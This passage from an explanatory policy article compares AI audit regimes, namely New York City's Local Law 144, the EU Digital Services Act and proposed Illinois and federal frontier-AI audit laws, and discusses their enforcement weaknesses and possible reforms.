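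Government testing avoids the problem of an auditor who wants to be rehired. Thirty days is also more time than many outside evaluators have had. But the public has little basis for trusting the framework, because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information. A company can tell customers that the government examined its model, but they won't know which tests the government ran or what would have counted as a failure.

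Nearly 30 countries support a joint statement in favor of independent AI evaluations, Jefferson Public Radio reports, citing the Finnish foreign ministry. The statement doesn't require developers to accept an evaluation. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries and California could combine their economic influence to persuade the largest companies to follow it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has one of its own.

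### What New York City's audit law achieved

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied earlier attempt to make companies audit AI. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city have needed an independent bias audit of each tool. The audit can't be more than a year old, and employers must publish a summary of it.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects members of different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

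Fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit when 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

The rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its score replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor. An employer can decide that its recruiters still make the real choice, and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues call the absence of a report "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has decided that the rules don't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

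New York City did little to check whether companies complied with Local Law 144. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, found that the responsible city agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so few could have complained. When the agency reviewed 32 companies itself, it found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

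The fines are also low, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations could cost about half a million dollars if the city detects them.

### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act produces many more audits because its requirements are harder to avoid. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission publishes a list of them, so anyone can see which companies must report. Each company must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report within three months of receiving it. It also has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

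The first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act came out in late 2024 and gave researchers and regulators detailed accounts of compliance that hadn't existed before. But the law requires platforms to assess and reduce broad "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, without specifying how much reduction is enough. Under the Commission's rules, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor who relies on those benchmarks may find that a company has met its own interpretation of a vague duty.

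It is harder to show that the audits changed the platforms. The first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, followed an investigation that the Commission opened almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. Some companies may have quietly fixed problems before an auditor arrived, but nobody has compared audited platforms with similar ones that had no audit.

### Which mistakes the new laws repeat

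The Illinois law improves most clearly on Local Law 144 in who decides whether it applies. It uses computing power and revenue, which are easier to determine than whether a recruiter relied mainly on a score. From 2027, large developers must also register, and the state will publish the list. If a company on the list has no audit report, outsiders will know something is wrong. A developer could still stay off the list by understating its training compute, and the state would need records or a whistleblower to discover this.

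Illinois and the Accord repeat the problem of letting companies supply the standard for their own audits. The FRONTIER Act would partly correct this, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and verifiers for the largest developers would judge whether those developers' frameworks were adequate. Judging adequacy is harder and leaves more room for disagreement, but an audit against the company's own wording can skip the most important question, which is whether the framework is adequate.

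Every audit requirement now in law lets the company choose and pay its auditor. After the Gujarat experiment, this is hard to defend as a permanent arrangement. Illinois could change it without rewriting the rest of SB 315, which already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the law. Legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the attorney general assign an auditor from a list of qualified ones.

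Illinois won't have to rely on complaints for enforcement, since it will receive a report every year. But New York's experience suggests that an agency can miss violations that are visible on a company's website. Signs of a weak AI audit, such as a monitor that the auditor never tested or a sample that was too small, will be much harder to spot. The state will need staff who can recognize these signs, and the fees from developers could help pay for those staff.

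A poor audit result should also have consequences. A New York employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the audit law. In Illinois, a developer that departs from its framework can face a penalty, but it has no separate duty to follow the auditor's recommendations. The European rule for platforms seems better because a company that rejects a recommendation must publicly explain why. Illinois could adopt this rule without letting auditors run the companies they audit.

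Daily penalties like those in the FRONTIER Act would put more pressure on a company to fix a problem quickly. Under the bill, a single violation lasting 90 days could cost $90 million. Illinois's only daily penalty is $1,000, for failing to register or to correct false registration details.

Finally, the American audit duties for frontier developers cover only catastrophic risk. An auditor in Illinois would not have to look for the pharmacist's dosage flaw or for chatbots that give voters the wrong registration deadline. Local Law 144 covered an ordinary harm but reached few employers. Although the new laws reach the largest developers, most of the harms that people already report are left to other laws or to whoever happens to test the product.
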